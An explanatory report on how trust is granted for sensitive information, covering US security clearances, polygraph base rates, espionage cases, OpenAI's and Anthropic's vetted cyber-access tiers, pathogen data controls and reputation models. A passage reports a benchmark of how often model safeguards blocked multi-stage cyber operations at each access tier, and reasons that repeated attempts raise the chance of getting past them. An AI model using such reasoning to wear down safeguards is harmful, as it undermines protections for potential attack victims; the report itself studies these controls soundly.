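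Even a low rate of such changes matters when a secret must be kept for years. If each member of a network has a 5 percent chance each year of ceasing to share its aims, about 23 percent will have done so after five years, and the chance that all members of a group of ten still share them is only about 8 percent. Most of those who change their minds will probably do nothing harmful with what they know, but the original judgement of their aims will be out of date.

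An author can deal with part of this by agreeing on permitted uses before sharing. The companies in the Frontier Model Forum put their permitted uses in writing, while Epoch's critics had to argue afterwards about what everyone had understood. The community probably helped produce the METR researchers whom Anthropic admitted in October 2026, since METR has close ties to effective altruism and had hired people from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. But Anthropic admitted them as staff of a named organisation, on terms that outsiders could read about and hold both sides to.

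## How does a security clearance decide whom to trust, and how often is it wrong?

The United States government trusts more than four million people with official secrets, according to testimony from a February 2026 congressional hearing, summarised in the Subcommittee on Government Operations' *Hearing Wrap Up*. Nobody could personally vouch for that many people, so the government relies on the security clearance, a formal decision, made after an investigation, that a person may see classified information. The three levels of clearance, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, reflect how much damage a leak would do. Intelligence agencies require extra approval to see some material, which is called "sensitive compartmented information".

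### From sponsor to decision

People can't apply for a security clearance on their own. A federal agency or one of its contractors must first sponsor them for a job that involves classified information, so an independent researcher can't get a clearance just to show that she is trustworthy. The sponsor normally has to choose a US citizen, which rules out many AI researchers in America.

The applicant then fills in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a questionnaire of more than 100 pages. She lists her homes and jobs over the past ten years and names people who knew her at the time. She also declares foreign relatives and contacts, debts, arrests, drug use and some kinds of mental illness. Lying on the form is a federal crime. A simpler questionnaire is being introduced, but officials had collected only about 300 completed copies by the end of June 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly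 Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting across the federal government.

Investigators compare the applicant's answers with criminal, financial and other records. For a Top Secret clearance they also interview her and people who know her, including some she didn't name. This is an advantage over vouching, which starts with people who like the candidate, because an investigator can also find people who don't, such as a former neighbour.

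An adjudicator, not the investigators, decides whether to grant a clearance, usually from the file alone and without meeting the applicant. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency is responsible for 85 percent of federal clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025). Adjudicators in every executive agency apply the same thirteen guidelines, which the Director of National Intelligence issued as Security Executive Agent in *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), often called SEAD 4. The guidelines fall roughly into three groups.

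| What the adjudicator looks for | Guidelines |
|---|---|
| Competing loyalties | Allegiance to the United States; foreign influence; foreign preference; outside activities |
| Weaknesses that somebody could exploit, or poor self-control | Sexual behaviour; financial considerations; alcohol consumption; drug involvement; psychological conditions; criminal conduct |
| Dishonesty and disregard for rules | Personal conduct; handling protected information; use of information technology |

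Each guideline gives adjudicators warning signs to look for and circumstances that make those signs less worrying. A brother abroad, for instance, is more worrying if his country is known to target Americans for their secrets, and less worrying if the applicant is unlikely ever to have to choose between him and the United States.

Adjudicators weigh everything they know about the applicant, good and bad, instead of adding up points. SEAD 4 calls this the "whole-person concept". Imagine two applicants who each owe $60,000. One ran up hospital bills, declared the debt and is paying it off. The other gambled the money away and left the debt off the form. The adjudicator considers why the debt arose, how recent it is, whether the applicant is likely to get into debt again and whether anyone could use the debt to put pressure on them. The first applicant has a good chance of getting a clearance,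 but the second probably doesn't. Leaving the debt off the form may hurt the second applicant more than the gambling, because the process depends on people telling the truth about themselves.

When in doubt, the adjudicator must decide in favour of national security by refusing the clearance. The government therefore rejects more trustworthy people (false positives) in order to admit fewer untrustworthy ones (false negatives). An adjudicator can still approve someone with a warning, or make an exception if the agency can manage the particular risk. People whose clearance is denied or revoked can usually ask for a review.

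A clearance only makes someone eligible to see secrets. Under the need-to-know rule, they can see only what their work requires, so an engineer who works on submarines isn't allowed to read about spy satellites, even with a Top Secret clearance.

Vetting also continues after admission. Until recently, investigators re-examined most cleared people only every few years. DCSA stopped ordering these reinvestigations in June 2026, with a few exceptions, and now relies on continuous vetting, in which computers check records and alert officials to an arrest or a new debt. Some alerts reveal things that no one had reported.

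Officials then have to find out what an alert means, and they are falling behind. From April to June 2026, the number of alerts waiting for an investigator rose from 9,000 to 27,000, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). Contractors complain that an open alert can stop an employee from moving to a new project while the employee keeps working with secrets on the old one.

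### How long a clearance takes

For a contractor's employee, a first Top Secret clearance takes 243 days on average, and a Secret clearance takes 197. DCSA gave these figures to an industry committee, and ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, published them. For Top Secret, starting the case takes 20 days, investigating it takes 97, and adjudicating it then takes another 126.

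Figures for the whole government are much lower. From January to March 2026, the average was 148 days for high-risk positions, which include those requiring Top Secret, and 85 days for moderate-risk ones, against targets of 75 and 40. These averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases, whereas the contractors' figures include every case. They also cover very many military recruits, as ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) points out. The contractors' figures are therefore a better guide to when a company's engineer can start.

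The backlog is growing again. The Performance Accountability Council's supplement reports that DCSA had more than 152,000 pending investigations in the third quarter, up from 98,000 in January. A chart in the council's main report also shows an increase, but gives 121,000 for the same quarter, and the council doesn't explain the difference. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that agencies had missed their time limits in nearly every phase and that the average wait for a first Top Secret clearance grew longer between fiscal years 2022 and 2025.

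Agencies let about 80 percent of workers start before the final decision, after a preliminary one based on a clean form, fingerprints and a few quick checks. Only about half of agencies supplied data for this estimate. The delays would still matter in an emergency. Horvitz's group and its partners took ten months to fix the software that screens DNA orders. An engineer who had to wait 243 days for a clearance first would have joined them with about two months left.

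### What the file leaves out

Adjudicators are supposed to consider discretion and sound judgement as well as loyalty, but in practice they mainly learn whether an applicant is vulnerable to pressure, has foreign ties or lied on the form.

Someone who has held a clearance before may have a record of leaving documents in the wrong place, but a new applicant has had no official secrets to mishandle. The adjudicator has to infer her discretion from whether she pays her debts and obeys the law. That is a reasonable guess, but some people who do both still gossip.

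Shared aims are even harder to assess. SEAD 4 says there is "no positive test for allegiance", so adjudicators look for signs of disloyalty and treat their absence as favorable. The allegiance they judge is also to the United States, not to any view of AI. An engineer who wants to build more powerful AI as fast as possible and one who wants to stop building it could both get a Top Secret clearance, since no guideline covers either opinion.

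Adjudicators assess the judgement people show in managing their lives, which has little to do with recognising a dangerous scientific result. Cleared people seldom need that skill, because officials have already decided what is secret and marked the documents. New AI research has no such markings, and a researcher with a clean security file might still give away a training method by publishing a chart of his costs.

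Adjudicators rely heavily on clearance holders' honesty, even for the things they do assess. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, describes Benjamin Bishop, a retired army officer who worked on cyber defence for the US military in Hawaii and held a high-level clearance. In 2011, aged 59, he began an affair with a 27-year-old Chinese student, to whom he later passed classified information. He had to report foreign contacts and listed her on his disclosure forms, but changed her name to a man's. He received a prison sentence of more than seven years.

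### The polygraph and the ten spies

Some agencies, mostly in intelligence, also use a polygraph, or lie detector, which records signs such as heart rate while an examiner asks questions. It seems to offer a look at what the person is hiding, which a file can't.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) estimates what would happen if the government used polygraphs to screen 10,000 employees, 10 of whom were spies. It assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that if one spy and one loyal employee were picked at random and tested, there would be a 90 percent chance that the spy's readings looked more deceptive. The Council's committee considered this better than polygraphs really achieve. Examiners can choose how suspicious a reading must be before somebody fails.

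| | Strict test, to catch most spies | Lenient test, to spare loyal employees |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Spies as a share of those who fail | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The strict test catches eight of the ten spies but also fails about 200 loyal people for each one. The lenient test fails few loyal people but misses eight spies. The trouble comes from the base rate, the share of untrustworthy people among all those screened. Here it is 1 in 1,000. The strict test catches 80 percent of spies and wrongly fails 16 percent of everyone else, so the chance that somebody who fails is a spy is

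(0.8 × 0.001) / (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.16 × 0.999) ≈ 0.5 percent.

For half of the people who fail the test to be spies, it would have to catch eight spies while failing only eight of the 9,990 loyal employees. If spies were rarer, a smaller share of those who failed would be spies. With ten spies among a million employees, the same strict test would catch eight and fail about 160,000 loyal people.

Screening works better when the fault is common. Suppose 50 people in a group of 1,000 would leak a secret, and a test could identify them as accurately as the strict polygraph identifies spies. It would catch 40 of them and fail 152 others, so about one in five people who failed would be a real leaker. Screening is therefore easier for an author who mainly fears gossips than for one who fears spies, although nobody has shown that a polygraph can predict who will gossip.

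The evidence behind the polygraph is also poor. The committee drew its estimates from 57 studies, nearly all of which tested questions about a specific incident, typically a mock crime. Screening questions are vaguer. An employee asked whether he has ever revealed classified information may not know whether a remark at a dinner party counts. An agency testing job applicants also has to guess from past behaviour, such as drug use, whether they will spy in future. The committee found only one field study directly relevant to testing applicants, and it was flawed.

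Spies can also train for the polygraph. In 1985, according to Herbig, Cuban intelligence gave practice tests to two American recruits, Marta Velazquez and Ana Montes. Montes became the top intelligence official on Cuba at the Defense Intelligence Agency and spied for Cuba for about 17 years.

Under SEAD 4, an agency may not reject or remove someone solely because of a polygraph examiner's reading of the charts. It needs other significant information, such as an admission during the interview. So the 1,598 loyal employees who fail the strict test should be investigated rather than lose their jobs. Most people with clearances never take a polygraph. An adjudicator can also draw on years of records, while a polygraph examiner has a few hours of readings.

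Combining sources should help. A second check as accurate as the strict polygraph, with independent mistakes, would reduce the 1,598 loyal suspects to about 256 and leave about six of the eight spies, which is still more than 40 loyal people for every spy. But the mistakes may not be independent, because a good cover story could get a spy past both checks. The committee thought such combinations were promising in theory but found no serious research on them.

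Base rates therefore limit the accuracy of clearances too, but nobody can calculate the effect as the committee did for the polygraph. To measure how many trustworthy people adjudicators reject, the government would have to clear some of the people it had refused and see whether they leaked, which would put secrets at risk.

### Who spied anyway

The opposite mistake, admitting the wrong person, sometimes ends in court. Herbig used public sources to study 209 Americans who committed espionage or closely related offences between 1947 and 2015. About two-thirds (138) held a security clearance when they began, 62 did not, and the status of the other nine is unknown.

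Offenders without clearances became more common over time. They made up 18 percent of those who began before 1980, 28 percent of those who began in the 1980s and 43 percent of those who began in 1990 or later. Of the 62, 16 passed only unclassified information. But clearances still played a part in many of these cases. Ten people relied on their memory of secrets and two kept documents after losing their access, so all 12 had presumably held clearances earlier. Another 22 worked with an accomplice who had, or had once had, access. Adding these 34 cases to the 138 means that either the offender or an accomplice had at some point passed vetting in 172 of the 209 cases, or 82 percent.

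Most of the cleared offenders probably meant to keep their promises when they were cleared. Half of those who began offending in 1990 or later were 40 or older at the time, which suggests that many turned in mid-career, a change an adjudicator can't foresee. But some, such as Montes and Walter Kendall Myers, were already working for a foreign government when adjudicators reviewed their files. Velazquez recruited Montes for Cuba in 1984, before Montes joined the Defense Intelligence Agency. Cuban officers recruited Myers and then encouraged him to find a job with access to secrets. He obtained a Top Secret clearance at the State Department and spied for about 30 years with his wife, who never had a clearance.

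The guidelines cover the main reasons people spied. Among those who began in 1990 or later, money was a motive for 28 percent and divided loyalty for 22 percent, which correspond to the guidelines on finances and foreign ties. Disgruntlement was close behind, but no guideline is devoted to it. A grudge against an employer usually develops after someone is hired, so it would be hard to find on the SF-86. History News Network reported that a 2002 study in the same series favoured attention to people who already had clearances over an intensive focus on new applicants.

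Known spies are rare. Of the 67 who began spying between 1990 and 2015, 37 held clearances at the time, or about 1.4 a year. If roughly four million people held clearances over that period, that is one new known spy a year for every 2.8 million of them. Even if the authorities catch only one spy in ten, the rate would be one in 280,000 a year, or about one in 14,000 over a 20-year career. The committee's hypothetical workforce was therefore generous to the polygraph, because it assumed a much higher rate of one spy in 1,000.

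These figures don't prove that clearances work. The process may keep out hundreds of would-be spies, or nearly all Americans who want such jobs may be loyal anyway. Herbig's cases also leave out cleared people who give away secrets through carelessness, and there may be far more of them.

### Warnings that nobody acted on

Some failures had little to do with the original decision to grant a clearance. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. He paid $540,000 in cash for a house while on a government salary, and he passed two polygraph tests before the FBI arrested him in 1994. His spending should have raised the kind of question the guideline on finances now covers, but for years nobody at the CIA pursued it far enough.

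Jack Teixeira posted secrets on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, while working on computer systems for an intelligence unit of the Air National Guard in Massachusetts. In the summer of 2022, when he was 20, colleagues saw him viewing highly secret material, including intercepted phone calls of Russian generals. A month later he was seen copying something onto a Post-it note. MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members in wake of Discord intel leak* (2023) reports that some supervisors knew he shouldn't have had access to the information, but they told him to shred his notes and didn't alert the proper authorities.

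The Air Force's inspector general found that people in Jack Teixeira's unit knew of as many as four separate incidents. A few knew most of the story and deliberately withheld details, according to the report quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman Who Allegedly Leaked Documents*. CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"* notes that his supervisors didn't know he was posting the material online, but they knew enough to ask. The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people.

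Teixeira's colleagues were in a similar position to friends in a trust network. They saw him every day, noticed that something was wrong and dealt with it quietly, although the rules required them to report it. Continuous vetting might not have helped, because automated checks of court and credit records can't detect someone writing on a Post-it note.

### What clearances are good for

Vetting can deter untrustworthy people even when it is poor at detecting them. The committee that criticised the polygraph still thought it probably deterred some security violations, discouraged some bad applicants and led people to admit things they would otherwise have hidden. These benefits depend on people believing that the polygraph works, but managers who believe it may relax other precautions because everyone has passed. A long form and an inquisitive investigator may deter people similarly, but they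 put off good applicants too. The Performance Accountability Council admits that many qualified people have given up on government work rather than go through vetting.

The greatest advantage of a clearance is that strangers can rely on it. A Navy laboratory in California and an Army office in Virginia apply the same thirteen guidelines, so neither needs to know who vouched for an engineer at the other. When somebody with a clearance moves within the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, the new office takes up to two days to accept the existing decision. It can also look up that decision in a government database. In an informal network, the engineer would need an introduction from somebody both sides trusted, each additional introduction would add a chance of error, and a spoken recommendation would leave no record to check.

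Adjudicators can still repeat one another's mistakes, because a common standard makes it easy to accept a clearance that another agency granted. If the first agency missed something about Montes, every later office that accepted her clearance missed it too.

Clearances also carry stronger penalties than a friend or most employers can threaten. Clearance holders sign a lifelong agreement not to disclose classified information, and those who break it can go to prison. Ronald Pelton, who sold secrets from memory after leaving his job at the National Security Agency, received a life sentence. Sentences have generally become shorter since 1990, but even a few years in prison deters people more than losing an invitation to a workshop.

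Most of these penalties depend on what information was disclosed, not on whether the person held a clearance. This matters for proposals to give clearances to AI companies' staff, because most AI research is unclassified. Passing even unclassified material to a foreign government can be a crime. But if a cleared engineer posted a company's unclassified training method online, prosecutors couldn't charge him with disclosing classified information. The company would have to rely on his confidentiality agreement and trade-secret law, as it would with an engineer who had no clearance.

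## How do AI companies now verify outsiders?

AI companies can't grant security clearances, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to copy part of the clearance process. Each has written criteria for who may apply, checks applicants against them, and admits people nobody at the company has met. Their programmes cover computer security, and approved members can use an AI model for work it would refuse to do for the public, such as writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious.

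Members get access to a model's capabilities, not to research findings, so a company can cut off anyone who turns out to be untrustworthy. An author can't take back a dangerous paper she has shared, but she can still learn from what the companies ask for and how their checks fail.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 to take into account who is making a request, since the purpose of a request can be unclear. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code." A programmer might type this to repair her software, and a thief might type it about software he has stolen.

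At first, individuals mainly had to prove their identity online. An outside firm, Persona, processed a photo of their government ID, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Organisations that wanted more permissive models could ask to join a separate, invitation-only group.

An identity check shows who somebody is, but not what they intend to do. A criminal with a genuine passport and a clean record could pass. The check mainly makes misuse riskier for the user, because the company knows whom to report, and makes it harder for expelled users to return under another name.

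In April OpenAI added higher tiers and said it would admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Members of the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model trained to refuse security work less often. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria", such as identity verification, so that it would not decide arbitrarily who got access. It also hoped to automate more of the process.

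OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and divides it into two levels. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware. Daybreak Red adds penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key, a small device that proves the account holder is present. The key protects against someone using a stolen password to get a member's access.

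Some of OpenAI's criteria are less objective, such as "risk considerations" and how much an applicant could strengthen computer security more broadly. Applicants can find out whether their security keys qualify, but not how OpenAI rates their contribution to the field. Applicants who complete every step may still be turned down.

Rejected applicants may never learn why they were refused. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a security researcher at a large company wrote that OpenAI had refused him even though Persona had confirmed his identity. Anthropic had approved him immediately, and OpenAI had approved a colleague on his team, so he suspected a software bug. OpenAI's support staff told him they couldn't explain or override the result and that applicants couldn't appeal. This is one person's account, but OpenAI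 has since confirmed that support staff can't override a refusal or give details of the checks behind it, although some applicants may now try again. It also acknowledged a technical error in its verification process that led it to remove some individual members and ask them to reapply.

Automation may make decisions more consistent, but it also removes the person who could notice a mistake. An adjudicator who refuses a security clearance can usually be asked to justify the decision in a review, and a friend who declines to vouch for someone can at least be asked why.

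OpenAI uses a different kind of check for organisations, which is contractual liability. Under its contract, a false statement on the application is a breach, and an organisation must cover third-party claims if somebody uses its access in violation of the terms. The usual limits on the organisation's liability don't apply. A company therefore has a financial reason to choose its users carefully, as it does under a confidentiality agreement. In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI tells applicants that it doesn't expect its measures to prevent all misuse.

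### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

Anthropic started in April by giving Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly, to a group it had chosen: 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It selected members of this arrangement, called Project Glasswing, mainly by how much other people depend on their systems. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that capabilities like the model's would soon spread, perhaps to people less committed to using them safely, and that defenders needed to act first.

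In June, Anthropic admitted another 150 organisations to its Project Glasswing cybersecurity programme, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) adds that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also reportedly received access.

Meanwhile, Anthropic ran a separate Cyber Verification Program, which loosened safeguards on its less powerful models for approved security professionals. In October it merged the two programs into one with three tiers.

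| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and flight software |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
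| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

The first tier is for security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers, and independent researchers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) asks individuals for a government ID, possibly a live selfie, and a description of their work. It asks organisations to verify their business and confirm that they protect their accounts.

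The second tier requires evidence of skill and experience. A penetration-testing firm can show an accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a flaw listed in the public CVE catalogue. A smaller firm without these must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers, and supply a recent contract, test report or client reference with confidential details removed. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough. A client reference is a form of vouching, so acquaintance still counts, but firms can submit other evidence instead.

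Anthropic doesn't explain why individuals can't apply for the second tier, but its security requirements may be the reason. Organisations must confirm that they run background checks, control the devices their testers use, give them accounts on the company's domain, and restrict outgoing network connections. Somebody who works alone has no employer to do any of this. A testing firm with a single recent CVE credit could apply for the second tier, while the hacker in Jakarta, with eight years of restraint and 40 reported flaws, could join only the first.

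The third tier is for teams that need to test systems whose failure could endanger lives or disrupt markets. Applicants must show that they have authority to test such systems. They must also describe what they can't do with Red Team Access, a requirement that resembles the need-to-know rule. Anthropic reviews every application with the US government but doesn't say what officials check or whether they can veto an applicant.

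Project Glasswing's members moved into this tier without new approval for the models they already used, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders*. So the first members of the strictest tier were organisations that Anthropic had selected before it published the new criteria. Many would probably have qualified anyway, but newcomers have to prove things that early members didn't.

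Anthropic also lists reasons it may refuse an organisation. In October it said it considers whether capabilities could be passed on, whether a government could compel the organisation to hand over access, and whether the organisation's customers are mainly military, intelligence or law-enforcement bodies. Applicants can't tell from this list how much risk would lead to a refusal.

By December the target for a Defense Access decision was two days, while Red Team Access reviews were taking longer than two weeks because of high demand. A security clearance takes months but involves far more checking. A refused applicant may apply again after seven days with better evidence, which lets trustworthy people correct a mistaken refusal but also gives dishonest ones another try.

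### What each tier permits

Anthropic tested the tiers on Claude Opus 5.5 with CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. The model attempted ten challenges five times each, for 50 trials at each level of access. Help Net Security reports that without programme access, the safeguards blocked all 50 at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

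The 16 failures under Red Team Access were therefore due to the model's limited abilities, not its safeguards. Moving from the first tier to the second removed the main obstacle to a complete attack, which is a good reason to require more evidence for access to the second tier.

The four successes under Defense Access also matter because individuals can join that tier. If each attempt succeeded independently 8 percent of the time, ten attempts would give about a 57 percent chance of at least one success. The real figure could be quite different, since the four successes may have come from only one or two easy challenges. A member who kept trying would also trigger many blocks, and Anthropic normally requires members to let it keep records so that it can spot misuse. Some organisations are exempt from this rule, but for the others, monitoring can catch someone the application process should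 have stopped.

This test measures what members can do, not how well Anthropic chooses them. To judge the selection process, outsiders would need to know how many applicants Anthropic refuses and how many approved members later misuse the models. Neither Anthropic's programme page nor OpenAI's help pages include these figures.

### Narrow or wide access

In April the two companies seemed to disagree about who should have these tools. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, said nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, said OpenAI didn't think it should be the sole judge of who gets its tools. She wanted to help everyone who needs defending, "not just reserve it for the Fortune 50", Gold reports in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful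 model at all levels*.

The argument for wide access is that attackers also choose small targets. A town's water supplier needs protection as much as a bank does, but is less likely to know anyone at an AI company. OpenAI also expected other developers to release similar models soon, including some that anyone could download, so a long delay would mostly hurt defenders.

Anthropic argued that even a short delay is valuable if defenders use it well. Its partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July. The count is Anthropic's own and covers only some of the partners, and the flaws may not all have been fixed, but it suggests that the head start was useful. When Anthropic expanded the project, it also conceded that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. Without those safeguards, wider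 access would have relied almost entirely on the honesty of whoever was admitted.

The two programmes differed less in practice than in rhetoric. OpenAI also limited its most permissive model to vetted organisations and researchers at first. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 organisations that had signed up to support the programme, eight of which are large banks or investment firms. Five of the 17 were already Glasswing partners. However, OpenAI gave grants to smaller security companies and, unlike Glasswing, let individuals verify themselves from the start.

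By the end of the year the companies had nearly swapped positions on access for independent researchers. Anthropic's Defense Access lets them use a Mythos model for defensive work with fewer blocks. With OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, they can use its flagship model, Astra, only with the same safeguards as everyone else, and OpenAI reserves looser safeguards on Astra for Daybreak Red. Both companies now have a lower level open to individuals and higher levels for organisations, so they now seem to disagree more about timing than about principle.

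### What carries over to shared research

An author choosing readers for a sensitive paper could borrow some of these methods by asking candidates for evidence that can be checked independently, having them state in writing why they want the research, and sharing more of it with some people than others. Anthropic limits its higher tiers to people on the team named in the application, which amounts to an access list.

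An author could also share an answer without sharing the method. In August, Anthropic began putting Mythos 5 inside security products that return a finished result, such as a suggested repair, and don't let customers question the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this carries much less risk because customers can't steer the model towards an attack. An author could test a colleague's model for a weakness and report the result without revealing how she found it. This works when the colleague needs a fix, but not when he needs to check her reasoning.

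The monitoring doesn't carry over to sharing research, since an author can't see what a reader does with an idea. Neither programme does much to test whether members can keep a secret. The companies have little reason to, because a member who tells a friend how well the model finds flaws may do no harm.

Glasswing produced sensitive information, because attackers can exploit flaws that haven't been repaired. For many unrepaired flaws it had found, Anthropic published only a hash of the details. Glasswing's partners had an unusually good reason to keep quiet, since most of the flaws they found were in their own systems and a leak would expose them to attack. A trust network for AI research usually can't rely on readers' interests matching the author's so closely.

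### Credentials for users of pathogen data

Neither company's cyber programme covers biology. Anthropic keeps its biological safeguards on for members of every tier, and OpenAI has restricted GPT-Rosalind, its biology model, to approved customers since April. A proposal for biological data is closer to the problem of sharing research, because people can take data away.

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) suggest sorting newly created data by how much it could help an AI model design a dangerous virus. Early evidence suggests that data matters in this way. Developers of two biological models left certain viral data out of training, and both models did worse on tasks involving viruses. When some of the researchers behind the proposal trained one of these models further on viruses that infect humans, its predictions about such viruses improved.

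| Level | Data | Main control on access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None, or optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access |
| 2 | How certain animal viruses spread, cross between species or escape detection | Accreditation of the user's identity |
| 3 | How human viruses spread, cause disease or evade immunity and treatment | Approval of the intended use |
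| 4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than known natural ones | Screening in advance |

The levels check a user's identity and plans separately, whereas an acquaintance vouching for the user tends to judge both together. Level 2 requires users to show who they are, and level 3 also requires someone to approve what they plan to do. A respected virologist could therefore pass the identity check but still have her project refused.

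For levels 3 and 4, Bloomfield and colleagues want scientists to work in "trusted research environments". A scientist sends her program to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results come out. Health researchers already study patient records this way. Because the scientist never gets a copy of the data, her access can be ended later, at least if the data is too large to memorise. These environments are expensive, especially for training large AI models, so Bloomfield and colleagues ask Congress to pay for a shared system that small laboratories can use.

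The proposal sets stricter fairness requirements than the companies do. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, and scientists would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal to a neutral body. This responds to complaints about the National Institutes of Health, whose committees can take months to decide on requests for genetic data and whose refusals are difficult or impossible to appeal. The Board would also be independent of the organisations that fund the research, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic judge applicants who are also their customers. OpenAI says that a purchase doesn't guarantee access. Anthropic has suggested that large cybersecurity projects might eventually be best run by an independent body.

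Writing the rules would be harder than the table suggests. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing policy for asking scientists what is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, because people will interpret the phrase differently. Their own draft definitions use the same phrase, but they want the Board to replace this wording with specific virus families, data types and quantities. They also concede that some models can already predict how well a virus will do from its genetic sequence alone. If that becomes common, the less restricted levels would contain much of what the stricter ones are meant to protect.

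The controls would lapse for a pathogen causing a serious outbreak, because sharing data quickly can then save lives. Other countries would also need to adopt similar rules, since a laboratory abroad could otherwise publish the same measurements openly.

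## How well does reputation hold against opportunists?

An opportunist earns trust in order to exploit it, or stays honest only until they could gain enough from betrayal. The founders of Mechanize disagreed openly with people who had trusted them, but nobody showed that they had acted in bad faith like this. Trust networks usually rely on reputation to protect against opportunists. Members who betray a secret lose their place in the network, and with it later secrets, introductions and jobs. Whether this deters them depends on how much they would lose and how much they could gain.

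### What a betrayal costs

Economists study this problem with a repeated game, a model in which the same people deal with one another again and again and remember how each behaved. Suppose membership of a network is worth 1 unit a year to a member. People care less about benefits that come later, so the model multiplies each benefit by a discount factor, here 0.9, for every year of waiting. Next year's membership is worth 0.9 today, and membership the year after is worth 0.81. If the others expel him for betraying a secret, he loses

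0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9.

A member who thinks only of himself will therefore keep any secret that he could sell for less than 9. If he expects the network to matter for only three more years, the sum stops after three terms and he would lose about 2.4 by betraying it. If the future is open-ended but the others discover only 30 percent of betrayals, his expected loss is 0.3 × 9, or 2.7.

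| How long membership matters | Every betrayal discovered | 30 percent discovered |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinitely | 9 | 2.7 |
| Three more years | 2.4 | 0.7 |

A member in the bottom right-hand corner would profit from selling a secret for less than one year's membership is worth to him. The model understates how many people keep their word because it leaves out conscience, friendship, lawsuits and prison, although an opportunist lacks the first two.

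Beliefs about AI could weaken this deterrent, though this is inferred from the model and nobody has measured the effect. Many people who work on AI safety think AI may transform the world within a few years. Someone who sees a 20 percent chance each year that membership will stop mattering has an effective discount factor of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and would lose 0.72 / 0.28, or about 2.6, by betraying the network. At 50 percent, the loss would be about 0.8. This holds even if they are wrong about AI, because the deterrent depends on the future they expect. Short timelines also have an advantage, since a secret may not have to last as long and people who fear a catastrophe soon have a stronger reason to be careful. But that fear doesn't restrain an opportunist, who doesn't share the author's aims.

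Large payoffs are a bigger problem. If a training method is worth 100 to a rival company, a member who sells it still gains 91, even if he is certain to lose his place. Membership would have to be worth more than 11 a year to deter him. A network can make membership more attractive, but it has little control over what AI companies will pay for a good idea.

Members also accumulate secrets, which makes betrayal more profitable. Suppose a member knows 20 secrets that he could sell for 1 each, and would lose 9 if the network expelled him. Selling one secret would be foolish, but selling all of them on the same day would bring him 20 for the same loss of 9, because the network can expel him only once. This is a reason to apply the need-to-know rule even to people who have never given cause for suspicion.

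### Keeping secrets until the last few

If everybody knows when a network will end, reputation should in theory fail from the start. In the final year, members have no future access to lose, so nobody would tell them anything. Membership is then worth nothing that year, so members have no reason to behave the year before, and so on back to the beginning.

Real people cooperate for longer than that, and *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), by the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson, explains how this could be rational. It models a chain store that fights off competitors. If rivals think there is even a small chance that the store enjoys fighting, a store that doesn't enjoy it has a reason to fight anyway until few rivals are left.

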